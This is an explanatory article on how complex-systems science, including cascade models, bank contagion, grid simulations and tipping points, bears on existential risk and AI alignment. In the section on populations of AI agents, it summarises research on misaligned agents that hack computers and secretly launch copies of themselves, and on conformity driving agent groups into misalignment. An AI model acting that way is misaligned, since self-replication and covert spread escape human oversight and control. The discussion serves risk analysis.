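# What complex-systems science offers to the study of existential risk and AI alignment

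## What complex-systems science studies and why it is applied to existential risk and AI

Complex-systems science studies systems with many interacting parts, such as ecosystems, economies, cities and electricity networks, and the behaviour that arises from their interactions. It draws on physics, biology and the social sciences. Existential-risk researchers use it to study how a local failure could grow into a global catastrophe. AI researchers use it to study the training of large models, the spread of AI through society and the behaviour of groups of AI systems.

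In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) declined to define complex systems formally but gave a rough definition that work on AI still quotes: a system "made up of a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way". Even someone who knows the properties of the parts and the laws of their interaction cannot easily infer the properties of the whole, though Simon allowed that these may follow from the parts in principle.

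The AI Safety Book's *Introduction to Complex Systems*, an online study guide, contrasts a bottle of water and a toaster with a living cell. Nobody can track every molecule in the bottle, but averages over the molecules give its temperature and pressure, so a large number of parts is not enough to make a system complex. The toaster has few parts, and they act in a fixed order. In the cell, many processes depend on one another, so neither averaging nor step-by-step tracing works well. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2020), in *An introduction to complex systems science and its applications*, describe the field's purpose as clarifying when standard assumptions fail and providing other frameworks for those cases.

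Simon used a parable to show how much the arrangement of parts can matter. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, build watches of about 1,000 parts, and whenever the telephone rings, the unfinished piece on the bench falls apart. Tempus assembles each watch in a single run. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, which makes 111 assemblies in all. If each added part carries a 0.01 chance of interruption, Tempus finishes an attempt about 44 times in a million (0.99^1000), while Hora finishes an assembly about nine times in ten (0.99^10). Simon roughly estimated that Tempus needs some 4,000 times as long per watch, though an exact calculation on the same assumptions gives about 2,000. Both men make equally complex watches and are interrupted at the same rate, so an inventory of parts would not reveal the difference.

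### Basic concepts

*Emergence* is the appearance in a whole of a property or pattern that no single part has. A flock of starlings, for example, forms large moving shapes that no single bird has. Researchers on language models often use the word more narrowly, for an ability that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Showing emergence in this narrower sense requires separate evidence that the ability depends on model size.

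A *feedback loop* is a chain of effects that returns to its cause. Positive feedback amplifies the original change. For example, rising house prices attract buyers who expect further rises, and their purchases push prices up. Negative feedback damps the change, as when a thermostat switches off the heating in a warm room. Delay can make even negative feedback overshoot. When hot water is slow to reach a shower, a person turns the tap too far, then too far back.

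In a *nonlinear* system, the size of an effect is not proportional to the size of its cause. Ten extra cars make no difference on an empty road, but they may bring traffic to a halt on a road close to capacity. Jacob Steinhardt's essay *Complex systems are hard to control* traces much of this behaviour to feedback, which can make a system resist a change or overreact to it.

A *complex adaptive system* is a complex system whose parts show *adaptation*, which means that they change their behaviour in response to one another and to their surroundings. The AI Safety Book's *Complex Systems for AI Safety* gives the example of a tax on bachelors in Argentina around 1900. The state waived the tax for any man who could prove that a woman had refused his proposal, so bachelors began paying women to say they had refused them. A forecast that assumed bachelors would not change their behaviour would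 have failed to predict these payments.

Failures can spread through a system or affect several parts at once. Two backup generators that each fail to start once in a hundred attempts will both fail once in ten thousand if their failures are independent. If the first generator stops and its load overwhelms the second, this is a *cascade*, in which a failure or change in one part triggers others in turn. If both generators fail because they draw on the same contaminated fuel, this is a *common-cause failure*, in which parts fail together because they share a dependency, without one triggering the other. Separating the generators' circuits would prevent the cascade but not the failure caused by the fuel.

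Published usage often blurs this distinction. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) collects definitions of *systemic risk* that differ in scope. Helbing's requires interdependent, cascading failures in a network, whereas Kaufman and Scott's includes any breakdown of an entire system as opposed to its individual parts. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) includes a defect in a foundation model, a large AI model on which developers build many products, in its discussion of cascading effects. Under the distinction above, a defect that appears in all of those products is a common cause, and a cascade begins only if one faulty product then disables another.

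*Tight coupling* means that parts of a system depend on each other so closely, and affect each other so fast, that there is little time or slack to stop a failure from spreading. A factory that receives components an hour before it needs them is tightly coupled to its supplier, and keeping a month's stock would loosen the link. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" for the claim that minor failures in highly complex and tightly coupled systems can combine into a catastrophe, even when each component appears to work as intended.

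A canoe illustrates several terms for sudden change. It is stable both upright and capsized on the same calm water, and having two stable states under the same conditions is called *bistability*. If the canoe leans far enough, it reaches a *tipping point*, a threshold beyond which a small further push moves a system to a different lasting state. Once the canoe has capsized, removing the push does not bring it upright again, and this dependence on history is called *hysteresis*. A canoe loaded too high also rolls back more slowly after each wave. Slower recovery is one *early warning signal*, a statistical change that theory predicts before some tipping points.

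Many mathematical models simplify how the parts of a system interact. In a *mean-field model*, each part responds to the average state of all the others, as though every driver in a city reacted to the average congestion and never to the car in front. This makes the equations manageable but ignores which parts are connected to which.

### Existential risk and alignment

*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The second part includes outcomes that people survive, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny. Researchers have no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate, so they look for mechanisms in smaller catastrophes and ask whether the same mechanisms could operate globally.

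How to model a danger depends partly on where it comes from. *Resilience* (2026) distinguishes shocks that reach a system from outside, such as earthquakes, from cases in which a system creates the conditions for its own failure. An insurer can estimate the probability that an earthquake will exceed a given magnitude, and then the share of a town that would collapse. A danger that builds up inside the system needs a different kind of model, which represents how the system's parts affect one another.

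*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) applies such a systems analysis to AI. It divides a catastrophe into four stages: an initial disturbance, its spread through a network, the compounding of its effects, and a transformation of the entire system. For instance, a software bug in one AI model might cause failures in other systems that depend on it. An analyst can use these stages to decide where to look for risks and where someone might intervene, but they don't establish how likely a real disturbance is to pass from the first stage to the last.

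*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Some authors set a wider standard. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) cites Stuart Russell's view that the fundamental challenge is to design systems whose objectives remain compatible with human values. A system that carries out a user's malicious plan meets the first standard but fails the second.

### Three objects of study

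Researchers apply these concepts to three objects, which differ in their parts and in what makes the parts change.

| Object | Parts | How the parts interact | What changes the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| World society and its infrastructure | People, organisations, machines | Trade, communication, law, physical supply | Learning, planning, new rules and equipment |
| A single neural network | Simple computing units and the connections between them | Numbers that pass along the connections | A training procedure, which usually ends before release |
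| A population of AI agents and people | Whole AI models and the people who deal with them | Messages, shared files, transactions | New instructions, stored memories, new model versions, human choices |

World society is the traditional object of study. *SYMBIOSIS* (2025) classes it as a complex adaptive system with feedback loops and time delays, and notes that it also generates the data developers use to train AI. Its infrastructure provides some of the plainest examples of cascades. Kolt and colleagues note that a power cut can disable internet connections, and that losing those connections can cause further power cuts.

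A *neural network* is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable connection strengths, or weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on examples. In language models, this error falls along a power law as developers increase model size, data or computation, so each doubling brings a similar proportional improvement. Particular abilities are much harder to forecast. Kolt and colleagues cite GPT-3, a 2020 language model that resembled earlier models in structure but, at its larger size, could learn a new task from a few examples in the user's request. Steinhardt maintains that such networks are complex adaptive systems, but this is disputed.

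The third object is a population of *AI agents* and people. An AI agent is an AI model that takes several steps towards a goal, usually with tools such as a web browser. Here the parts are entire models, and the group can go wrong even when each member behaves well in separate tests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes systemic risks to the interactions of AI systems with one another and with human institutions, even where each system works exactly as intended. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that pressure to conform can drive a population of individually aligned agents into a persistent misaligned state.

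The number of AI agents may also matter in itself. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, consider misaligned agents that break into computers and secretly launch more agents there. In their equation, the population's growth rate depends on its skill at cyberattack. If the agents do not collaborate, the population grows only when each agent's skill exceeds a threshold. If they do collaborate, larger groups are more skilled, so a population above a critical size grows and one below it shrinks, even when the individual agents are equally capable. Crawley and Tanaka conclude that red teaming, in which testers deliberately search for dangerous behaviour, cannot guarantee the safety of a large population if the testers examine only a small one. This result is theoretical, and how well it applies in practice depends on how capability really grows with population size.

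For these reasons, a lesson proved for one object need not hold for another. Testing a single model does not show what a thousand interacting copies will do. A finding about committees of people may depend on their different upbringings and interests, which copies of one model lack. The Argentine bachelors read a new regulation and looked for a way around it, which the weights of a neural network do not do.

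### How the ideas reached AI safety

When Simon wrote, two programmes were already looking for principles common to very different systems. General systems theory sought properties that physical, biological and social systems share, and cybernetics analysed machines and organisms through feedback. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts how, in the late twentieth century, "complex adaptive systems" became a common language for studying interacting agents that learn and evolve together.

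Safety engineers developed related ideas by studying accidents. Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, treats safety as an emergent property that engineers can control only by considering machines, people and institutions together. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets out her lessons for people who work on AI and finds that neither the research literature nor policy proposals had yet incorporated them. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) also cites Leveson, along with John Gall's *The Systems Bible*, a book of maxims about how systems behave and fail.

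In their 2022 essay "Complex Systems for AI Safety", Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued that deep-learning models (neural networks with many layers), the organisations that run them and the AI research community are all complex systems. They took several lessons from Gall, including his maxim that a large system made by enlarging a small one does not behave like the small one. From this they inferred that an aligned model might not stay fully aligned as developers scale it up. One reader objected that analysing nonlinear systems by their parts can work when the analysis uses statistics and differential equations, as epidemic models do. Another asked how a method that relies on repeated trials would help if the first serious failure of an AI system left no chance of a second attempt.

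Hendrycks (2024) expanded the argument into a chapter of the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, which classifies both AI systems and the societies around them as complex systems. According to the book's study guide (AI Safety Book), a small system's safety doesn't guarantee that a larger one will be safe, but cautiously enlarging a small safe system is still more likely to succeed than building a large, highly complex one from scratch.

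*Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (Kolt et al., 2025) brought the idea into a peer-reviewed journal, *Patterns*, which published the final version in August 2025. Two of its three authors are in a law faculty and the third is in a mathematics department. It is a review article that uses other researchers' findings from separate fields to support proposals for early and adaptable regulation.

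### Kinds of evidence

Simon opened his paper by warning that the value of comparing unlike systems depends on whether their similarities are "significant or superficial". In practice, this means asking whether each piece of evidence shows a mechanism or only a resemblance, such as two graphs with the same sudden bend. To show a mechanism, a researcher has to identify the parts, state how one affects another, and give reason to believe that changing that influence would change the result.

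In their review, Kolt and colleagues use complex-systems ideas both to describe a measurable process and to draw an analogy. They describe algorithms whose predictions of house prices influence actual prices, which then enter the next predictions. Researchers can measure each link in that loop. They also compare the sudden appearance of abilities in AI models to water freezing at a certain temperature. Physicists can explain freezing through the forces between molecules. The comparison with AI would be similarly well supported if someone identified the interacting quantities inside a model and used them to predict the threshold at which an ability appears before training reached it.

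Some kinds of evidence come closer to such a demonstration than others. A mathematical model shows with certainty what follows from its assumptions, but not whether any real system satisfies them. Natural records, such as layers of sediment, can show that a lake or a climate once changed abruptly, but often several causes could explain the same record. Accident investigators can reconstruct the order of events in detail, but they rarely examine similar plants that ran without trouble, so their reports do not give a failure rate. Historians of collapse have few cases, which differ from one another in many ways at once.

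In experiments on AI models and groups of agents, researchers can change one factor while holding the others fixed, though usually in systems much smaller than those in commercial use. Analogies, such as one between a bureaucracy and a neural network, can suggest what to test, but they need independent support before they count as evidence of a mechanism. Engineers can also test a theory by removing the link it identifies as the cause of failures. If failures then become rarer than in comparable systems that keep the link, the result supports the theory.

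## Mathematical models of cascading failure

### Branching processes

The simplest model of a cascade is a *branching process*, in which one part's failure can trigger further failures, each of which can trigger more. Its main quantity is R, the average number of failures that each failure directly triggers. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for the average number of people whom one infected person infects.

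If R is 0.5, the first failure leads on average to half a failure in the next round, a quarter in the round after that, and so on. The expected total, including the first failure, is 1 + R + R² + R³ + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1. This gives 2 failures at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. If an engineer knows only that R is between 0.9 and 0.99, the expected total could be anywhere from 10 to 100 failures.

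At R = 1 each round is on average as large as the one before, so the average total number of failures is infinite. Individual cascades still die out, because eventually a round triggers no further failures, but very large cascades are common enough to keep the average infinite. If the number of failures each failure triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how many independent rare events occur, then about 8% of cascades reach at least 100 failures and about 0.8% reach at least 10,000. Raising the size threshold a hundredfold therefore makes cascades only ten times rarer. Cascade sizes follow a power law with exponent 3/2, meaning the probability of exactly n failures falls roughly in proportion to 1/n^1.5.

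When R is above 1, a cascade can grow until no parts are left to break, but most cascades may still die out first. Under the same Poisson assumption, about 82% die out on their own at R = 1.1. A run of small failures is therefore weak evidence that R is below 1.

The branching-process calculation assumes that the branches of a cascade grow independently, which is roughly true if the network has few short loops. Real power grids have more short loops than random networks do. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) compared the calculation with simulated cascades on the layouts of two connected grids in the south-eastern United States, with 439 and 504 junctions. The simulations used a "sandpile" rule, under which a junction that exceeds its capacity passes one unit of load to each neighbour. The calculation agreed well with the simulated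 cascades despite the short loops.

### Watts's threshold model

In a branching process, R is an input. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, derived it from the structure of a network and a rule for its nodes. He was modelling people who copy one another's decisions, such as whether to adopt a new technology, but he placed failures in power networks in the same broad class of problems. Applied to failure, the rule is that a node fails when at least a fraction f of its neighbours has failed. The links between nodes are random, and each node has z neighbours on average.

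With a threshold of f = 0.18, a node with five neighbours fails as soon as one of them does, because 20% of its neighbours have then failed. A node with six neighbours survives the first failure (16.7%) and fails at the second. In general, a single failed neighbour is enough to make a node fail if the node has at most K neighbours, where K is 1/f rounded down (here, 5). Watts calls such nodes *vulnerable*. While a cascade is still small, hardly any node has two failed neighbours, so only vulnerable nodes can pass the failure on.

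To find R, follow a random link away from a failed node. The link is more likely to lead to a node with many neighbours than to one with few, in proportion to the number of neighbours k. If k is at most K, that node fails and exposes its k − 1 other neighbours. In a random network, k follows a Poisson distribution with mean z, and the average over all nodes simplifies to

R = z × P(Poisson(z) ≤ K − 2).

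A *global cascade*, which Watts defines as one that reaches a finite fraction of an infinitely large network, is possible when this quantity exceeds 1. With f = 0.18, the formula uses the probability that a Poisson variable is at most 3. For z = 3 this probability is 0.647, so R is about 1.94 and a single failure can start a global cascade. For z = 6 it is 0.151, so R is about 0.91, too low for a single failure to start one. The tutorial *Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2014) derives the same condition by working out whether a very small fraction of failed nodes grows or shrinks over time.

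Each additional link in this model has two opposite effects. It gives failures another path to travel, which raises the first factor in the formula, but it also makes each neighbour a smaller share of a node's neighbourhood, so fewer nodes fail when a single neighbour does, which lowers the second factor. With f = 0.18, global cascades are possible when z lies between about 1.02 and 5.76. Below this range, the network consists of small separate pieces. Above it, the network is well connected, but most of its nodes are too stable to start a cascade. This result depends on the threshold rule. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, describes a standard model of disease in which more contacts instead make an epidemic easier.

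The distribution of cascade sizes also differs between the two ends of the range. Near the lower end, cascade sizes vary widely and follow the same 3/2 power law as in a branching process at R = 1. Near the upper end, almost every cascade stops immediately, but a rare one spreads to nearly the whole network, because once many nodes have failed, even stable nodes have several failed neighbours and can fail too. In 1,000 simulated trials near the upper end, Watts saw one global cascade. Someone who had watched a few hundred of those trials would probably have judged the network safe, and the failure that triggered the cascade would have looked like any other beforehand.

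The formula is exact only for infinitely large networks. In Watts's finite simulations the upper limit was near z = 6.14, so rare global cascades could still occur at z = 6. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) also found global cascades in simulations well inside the region where the theory predicts none. It attributes them to failures that spread from one cluster of vulnerable nodes to another, which the theory leaves out.

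A network becomes more prone to global cascades when thresholds vary from node to node, because a node with a low threshold may have many links through which to spread a failure. Variation in the number of links makes global cascades less likely, because nodes that are vulnerable because they have few neighbours can pass a failure to only those few. Watts acknowledged that there were too few data on the sizes of real cascades to tell which real systems, if any, followed either of his two patterns.

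### Interdependent networks

Some networks depend on each other, as power and communication networks do. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two random networks, A and B, in which every node in A depends on one node in B and vice versa. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected piece of its own network.

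The cascade starts when some nodes in A fail at random, and their partners in B fail too. The losses also cut other nodes off from the main piece of A. Those nodes stop working, and so do their partners in B. This cuts more nodes off from the main piece of B, which disables more nodes in A. The failures go back and forth until a round causes no new damage or nothing is left.

A single random network keeps a large connected piece as long as its surviving nodes average more than one link each. Two interdependent networks need an average of more than about 2.46. If nodes start with an average of four links, a single network can lose up to 75% of them before the large connected piece disappears, while an interdependent pair can lose only about 39%. For this case, the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues give the following shares of the original nodes that still work.

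| Nodes removed at random from A | Still working, single network | Still working, each of two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

As damage increases, the single network shrinks gradually to nothing. The interdependent pair still has 31% of its nodes working at the threshold, but slightly more damage makes them all fail. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes the same contrast between a continuous transition in isolated networks and an abrupt collapse in interdependent ones.

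The collapse is abrupt because losses in each network cause more losses in the other, a positive feedback loop. When 35% of the nodes are removed, the second round does slightly more damage than the first, but each later round does less than the one before, and the process settles. When 40% are removed, the share of working nodes falls from 60% to 53%, 43%, 39% and 36% over the first four rounds. The losses keep shrinking for several more rounds, then grow again until no working piece remains. This slow middle phase lasts for many rounds when the share of nodes removed is close to the threshold.

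Interdependence also reverses the effect of hubs on a network's tolerance of random failures. A single network with a few very well-connected nodes and many poorly connected ones tolerates such failures well, because the hubs hold it together. In the interdependent model, a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner that is easily cut off. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, for the same average number of links, interdependent networks with a more uneven spread of links collapsed after less damage.

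In this model a link between the networks can only transmit harm. The links that Brummitt and colleagues studied carry load, so a neighbouring network can also absorb the excess. When they raised the chance that a node in one simulated network has a link to the other from 0.0005 to 0.075, the chance of a large cascade in either network fell by 70%. With still more links it rose again, because each network could push load onto the other and because the added links increased total capacity, which let a cascade release more load. Even the moderate number of links that made large cascades less likely in each network made the largest cascades in the combined system larger. Two grid operators who add links to reduce their own risk could therefore increase the risk to the combined system.

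### Contagion between banks

Loans between banks can pass a loss from one bank to another, and they can also divide it among several. *On Watts' Cascade Model with Random Link Weights* (Hurd and Gleeson, 2012) extends Watts's model to links of varying strength, with financial networks in mind. Most models of bank contagion track money directly.

*Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (Haldane and May, 2011) describes a model of how one bank's failure can cause others to fail. Each bank holds outside assets and loans to other banks, and owes money to depositors and other banks. Its capital is what it holds minus what it owes. A shock destroys part of one bank's outside assets. If the loss exceeds its capital, the bank fails, and its creditor banks lose some or all of what they lent it. Any creditor whose loss exceeds its own capital fails in the next round. Much of the paper's analysis uses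 a mean-field version from *Systemic risk* (May and Arinaminpathy, 2009), in which every bank has the same size, capital and number of creditors.

Suppose each bank has outside assets of 80, loans to other banks of 20, borrowing from other banks of 20 and capital of 4, and depositors have first claim on a failed bank. A shock destroys 16 of one bank's outside assets. Its capital absorbs 4, and its creditor banks lose the remaining 12. Two creditors would lose 6 each and fail, but four would lose 3 each and survive. If the shock instead destroys 32, the creditor banks lose all 20 that they lent. Two creditors would lose 10 each, four would lose 5 each, and all would fail in either case. With four creditors instead of two, fewer banks fail after the smaller shock and more fail after the larger one.

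Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, proved a general version of this reversal. In their model, each of *n* banks expects a return of *a* and must first pay *v* to outside creditors, such as depositors, which leaves *a* − *v* to spare. A shock then hits one bank, and its critical size is *n*(*a* − *v*), the whole system's spare money. They compared a ring, in which each bank owes all its interbank debt to one other bank, with a complete network, in which each bank owes an equal amount to every other. If interbank debts are large enough to transmit the losses, the complete network is the most stable for shocks below the critical size, and the ring is the least stable. Above the critical size, the two tie as the least stable, and a network divided into weakly connected groups of banks is more stable.

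With ten banks that each have 2 to spare, the critical size is 20. The model gives these numbers of failures, including the bank the shock hits.

| Arrangement of ten banks | Shock of 15 | Shock of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 7 | 10 |
| Complete network | 1 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, each complete | 5 | 5 |

A shock of 15 leaves the first bank 13 short after it has used its own spare money. In the complete network, nine creditors share the shortfall and lose about 1.4 each, less than the 2 each has spare. In the ring, the whole shortfall passes to one bank, which uses up its 2 and passes the remaining 11 to the next, and so on. A shock of 25 is more than all ten banks together can absorb. If the banks form two separate groups of five, the loss stays in one group, and that group's depositors and other outside creditors bear what its banks cannot pay. Separation protects the other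 five banks from this shock, but when the shock is 15 it leads to four more failures than the complete network. Which arrangement is safer therefore depends on the size of the shocks, which the model does not predict.

Loans are only one channel of contagion, and Haldane and May considered them less important than falling asset prices. When a failing bank sells its assets in a hurry, their prices drop, which weakens every other bank that holds them. A loss on loans shrinks at each step if it is divided among many creditors, but a fall in prices gets worse as more banks fail. In a third channel, a bank that fears a shortage of cash calls in its loans, and the banks that must repay then call in theirs.

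Haldane and May also used a small calculation to show how banks can fail together without contagion. Suppose there are five banks and five kinds of asset, and each asset has an independent 1% chance of losing enough value to ruin a bank that holds nothing else. If each bank holds a different asset, any one bank has a 1% chance of failing, and the chance that all five fail is one in ten billion. If each bank instead holds a fifth of every asset, their formula gives any one bank about a 26 in ten billion chance of failing. Identical banks fail at the same moment, which is a common-cause failure, so this is also the chance that all five fail. Diversifying makes each bank far safer but makes the collapse of the whole system about 26 times as likely. Both system-wide probabilities are tiny only because the calculation assumes that the assets lose value independently, which is often untrue in a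 crisis.

### Tests against models of real power grids

All of these models simplify heavily, and power engineers have objected that electricity does not spread from neighbour to neighbour. When a transmission line fails, its current moves at once to other paths according to the laws of electrical circuits, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. *Topological models*, which contain only a map of nodes and links, leave out these laws.

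Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much the omission matters. Using data on 40 areas of the eastern North American grid, with 29,261 nodes in all, they disabled up to ten nodes in each area, chosen at random or by criteria such as the most links or the heaviest flow of power. They then compared two topological measures of the damage with the size of the blackout in a simulation that calculated power flows and switched off overloaded lines.

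Averaged over many simulations, the measures showed similar trends, and most kinds of targeted attack were worse than random failure by every measure. For individual simulations, the measures agreed poorly. One topological measure, the share of generators that an average node could no longer reach, had a correlation with blackout size of 0.48 across all simulations and only 0.21 for random failures. Many disturbances that cut off less than 10% of generators still caused very large blackouts.

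The choice of model also changed the practical advice. An earlier topological study, which drew attention from the American government and press, had argued that attacks on nodes with little traffic could cause disproportionately large failures. In the power-flow simulations of Hines and colleagues, disabling the ten nodes with the least traffic blacked out 5% of the load on average, compared with 72% for the ten with the most traffic. The two studies defined traffic differently, so their results are not exactly comparable, but an operator who relied on the first would have protected the wrong substations.

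Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, similarly tested Watts's model and the interdependent-network model on a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid. They first compared Watts's model with a power-flow model on five kinds of network. The order from most to least robust was nearly the same in both models. However, in the power-flow model the grid was much more fragile, and its performance declined gradually as the initial damage increased, without the sharp transition seen in Watts's model.

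Korkali and colleagues then connected the grid to a communication network and varied the share of nodes linked across the two. In these power-flow simulations, the effect of adding connections depended on what the connections did, whereas in the model of Buldyrev and colleagues more connections always made the system more fragile. In two of the three versions, the communication network carried reports of overloaded lines to a control centre, which reduced supply or demand before the overload could spread. More connections made these versions more robust, even when a loss of power could disable communication equipment. In the third version, a power node stopped working as soon as its communication node failed, and more connections made the grid more fragile.

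The third version partly supports Buldyrev and colleagues, because their conclusion reappears once their central assumption holds. Korkali and colleagues consider that assumption extreme and unrealistic, because engineers install backup batteries and take other precautions to keep a failure in one network from disabling the other. Their argument depends on those precautions working, and only accident reports can show how often they do. Their power-flow models are also simplified, and they compared them with other models rather than with a record of actual blackouts.

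Brummitt and colleagues found that the branching-process calculation agreed with simulations on real grid layouts, which shows that the loops in a real grid do not make the calculation inaccurate. This only partly answers the engineers' objection, because the simulated load still moved only to neighbouring junctions, which is the feature they dispute.

Bank models have met a similar complaint. The physicist Neil Johnson argued that nobody should base policy on a toy model before testing it statistically, and compared using an untested one to flying in a paper plane enlarged to the size of an airliner, according to Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?* In another essay in the same issue of *Nature*, the economist Thomas Lux wrote that anyone studying systemic risk in banking needs to take account of existing research on networks.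 Haldane and May themselves called their models "deliberately oversimplified" and their policy lessons tentative. Those lessons included larger capital reserves for the banks whose failure would do the most damage to others.

### What a model can establish

A model of this kind can prove that a mechanism is possible. Before anyone worked out the mathematics, it was not obvious that two networks that each degrade gradually could collapse abruptly once they depended on each other. A model can also identify the conditions a result depends on, often by showing where the result stops holding. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that the ring is especially fragile because debt is nonlinear, in that a bank either pays in full or defaults. In their related work on industries that supply one another, where effects are proportional to their causes, a ring is as stable as any other regular arrangement.

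Researchers can use these conditions to decide what to measure before applying a model to a new system. To apply Watts's model to a group of AI agents, for example, they would need evidence that an agent fails when a certain fraction of the agents it interacts with have failed. If a single bad message is enough to make an agent fail, extra links would help the failure spread, and Watts's reassuring result for dense networks would not apply.

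No model described here gives the probability of a global catastrophe. Estimating it would require knowing how often triggering events occur, how far each would spread in the real world, and whether people could recover afterwards. The models address only how far an event spreads, and only for assumed values of quantities such as R. In these models, disaster also means the loss of a connected network or the default of every bank, and humanity could survive either.

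Better data on small cascades would not easily fill the gap. If each failure triggers a Poisson-distributed number of further failures with mean R, a record of 500 cascades would include about 13 that reach 1,000 failures when R = 1 and about 8 when R = 0.99, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Yet the probability that a cascade reaches a billion failures is about 1 in 40,000 when R = 1 and effectively zero when R = 0.99. Researchers face the same difficulty when they estimate the risk of unprecedented disasters from historical records of heavy-tailed losses, in which a few events account for most of the damage.

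## Tipping points and their warning signs, in theory and in nature

Small cascades give little warning of very large ones, but researchers are more hopeful about anticipating collapses that occur when slowly changing conditions push a system past a tipping point. Theory predicts that systems recover more slowly from disturbances before some tipping points, and this slowing leaves measurable traces. Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for these traces in lakes, beehives and ocean currents, with mixed results.

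### The fold model

One of the simplest equations with a tipping point is

dx/dt = r + x − x³.

For example, let x be the murkiness of a lake, negative for clear water and positive for murky water. The left-hand side is how fast x changes, and r is an outside push, such as fertiliser washing in from farms. The lake stays as it is when the right-hand side equals zero.

With r = 0, this happens at x = −1, 0 and 1. If x is slightly above 0, the right-hand side is positive and x rises until it reaches 1. If x is slightly below 0, it falls to −1. The state at 0 is therefore unstable, while the clear state at −1 and the murky state at 1 are stable. The lake is bistable, and its past determines which stable state it is in.

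Suppose the lake is clear and r slowly rises. The clear state moves up from −1 and the unstable point moves down from 0. They meet at x = −1/√3, or about −0.577, when r = 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. Beyond that value of r neither exists, and the lake moves to the only stable state left, the murky one, at about 1.155. Mathematicians call this meeting and disappearance of two states a *fold* or *saddle-node bifurcation*.

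Reducing r to just below 0.385 does not clear the water, because the murky state still exists there. It exists even at r = 0, where the lake stays at x = 1. The murky state vanishes only at r = −0.385, and the lake then becomes clear again. Because of this effect, called hysteresis, a manager has to reduce the push by 0.77, well past its starting value, to undo a change that a tiny final increase set off.

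Shallow lakes are the standard example of a tipping point in ecology. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes the theory that added nutrients take a lake through a fold, from clear water with rooted plants to murky water full of algae. Both thresholds are easy to find from the equation, but *Generalized Mechanism Model for Ecosystem Hysteresis* notes that they are still hard to predict from the data available on a real ecosystem.

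### Critical slowing down

A small disturbance to a stable state shrinks at a rate k, the *recovery rate*. In the fold model, k equals 3x² − 1, which gives the following values for the clear state.

| Push r | Clear state x | Distance to the unstable point | Recovery rate k | Time for a small disturbance to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.35 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
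| 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 3.7 |

The decline of k to zero at the fold is called *critical slowing down*, and it is steepest at the end. When r reaches 0.30, the lake is 78% of the way to the threshold, but k has fallen by only a little more than half. Close to the fold, k is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance.

Weather constantly disturbs a real lake, so researchers can measure k without disturbing the lake themselves. If random disturbances add one unit of variance per unit of time, and recovery removes 2k times the current variance, the two balance when the variance is 1/(2k). The correlation between values one unit of time apart, called the *autocorrelation*, is exp(−k).

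If k falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises tenfold, from 0.5 to 5, and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. The lake now drifts further from its resting state and takes longer to return, so each measurement resembles the one before.

Both numbers can also rise for other reasons. Stormier weather increases the variance even if k stays the same, and longer-lasting disturbances increase the autocorrelation. Slowing down also becomes harder to measure as it progresses, because successive values carry less independent information. An estimate of the variance from 100 time units of data has a standard error of about 14% when k = 1 and about 45% when k = 0.1, according to a formula in Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*.

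### Drift, shocks and speed

The lake can also tip without r drifting up to 0.385. If r stays at 0.30, a single storm that raises x by more than 0.45 pushes the lake past the unstable point, and the lake then turns murky without further disturbance. The recovery rate gives no warning because it stays constant until the storm. Drift and shocks often combine. As r rises, the distance to the unstable point shrinks, so an ordinary storm may tip the lake before r reaches 0.385.

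A system can also tip because conditions change too fast. A forest whose seeds spread one kilometre a decade can't keep up with a climate zone that moves faster than that. The equation dx/dt = (x + s)² − 1 behaves in the same way. For every fixed value of the condition s, there is a stable state at x = −s − 1 with a recovery rate of 2. If s rises at a steady speed v, the gap y = x + s follows dy/dt = y² − 1 + v. When v is below 1, the system can trail behind its moving stable state. When v is above 1, the right-hand side is always positive and x runs away. No fixed value of s causes this tipping, and measuring the recovery rate with s held fixed would give 2 every time.

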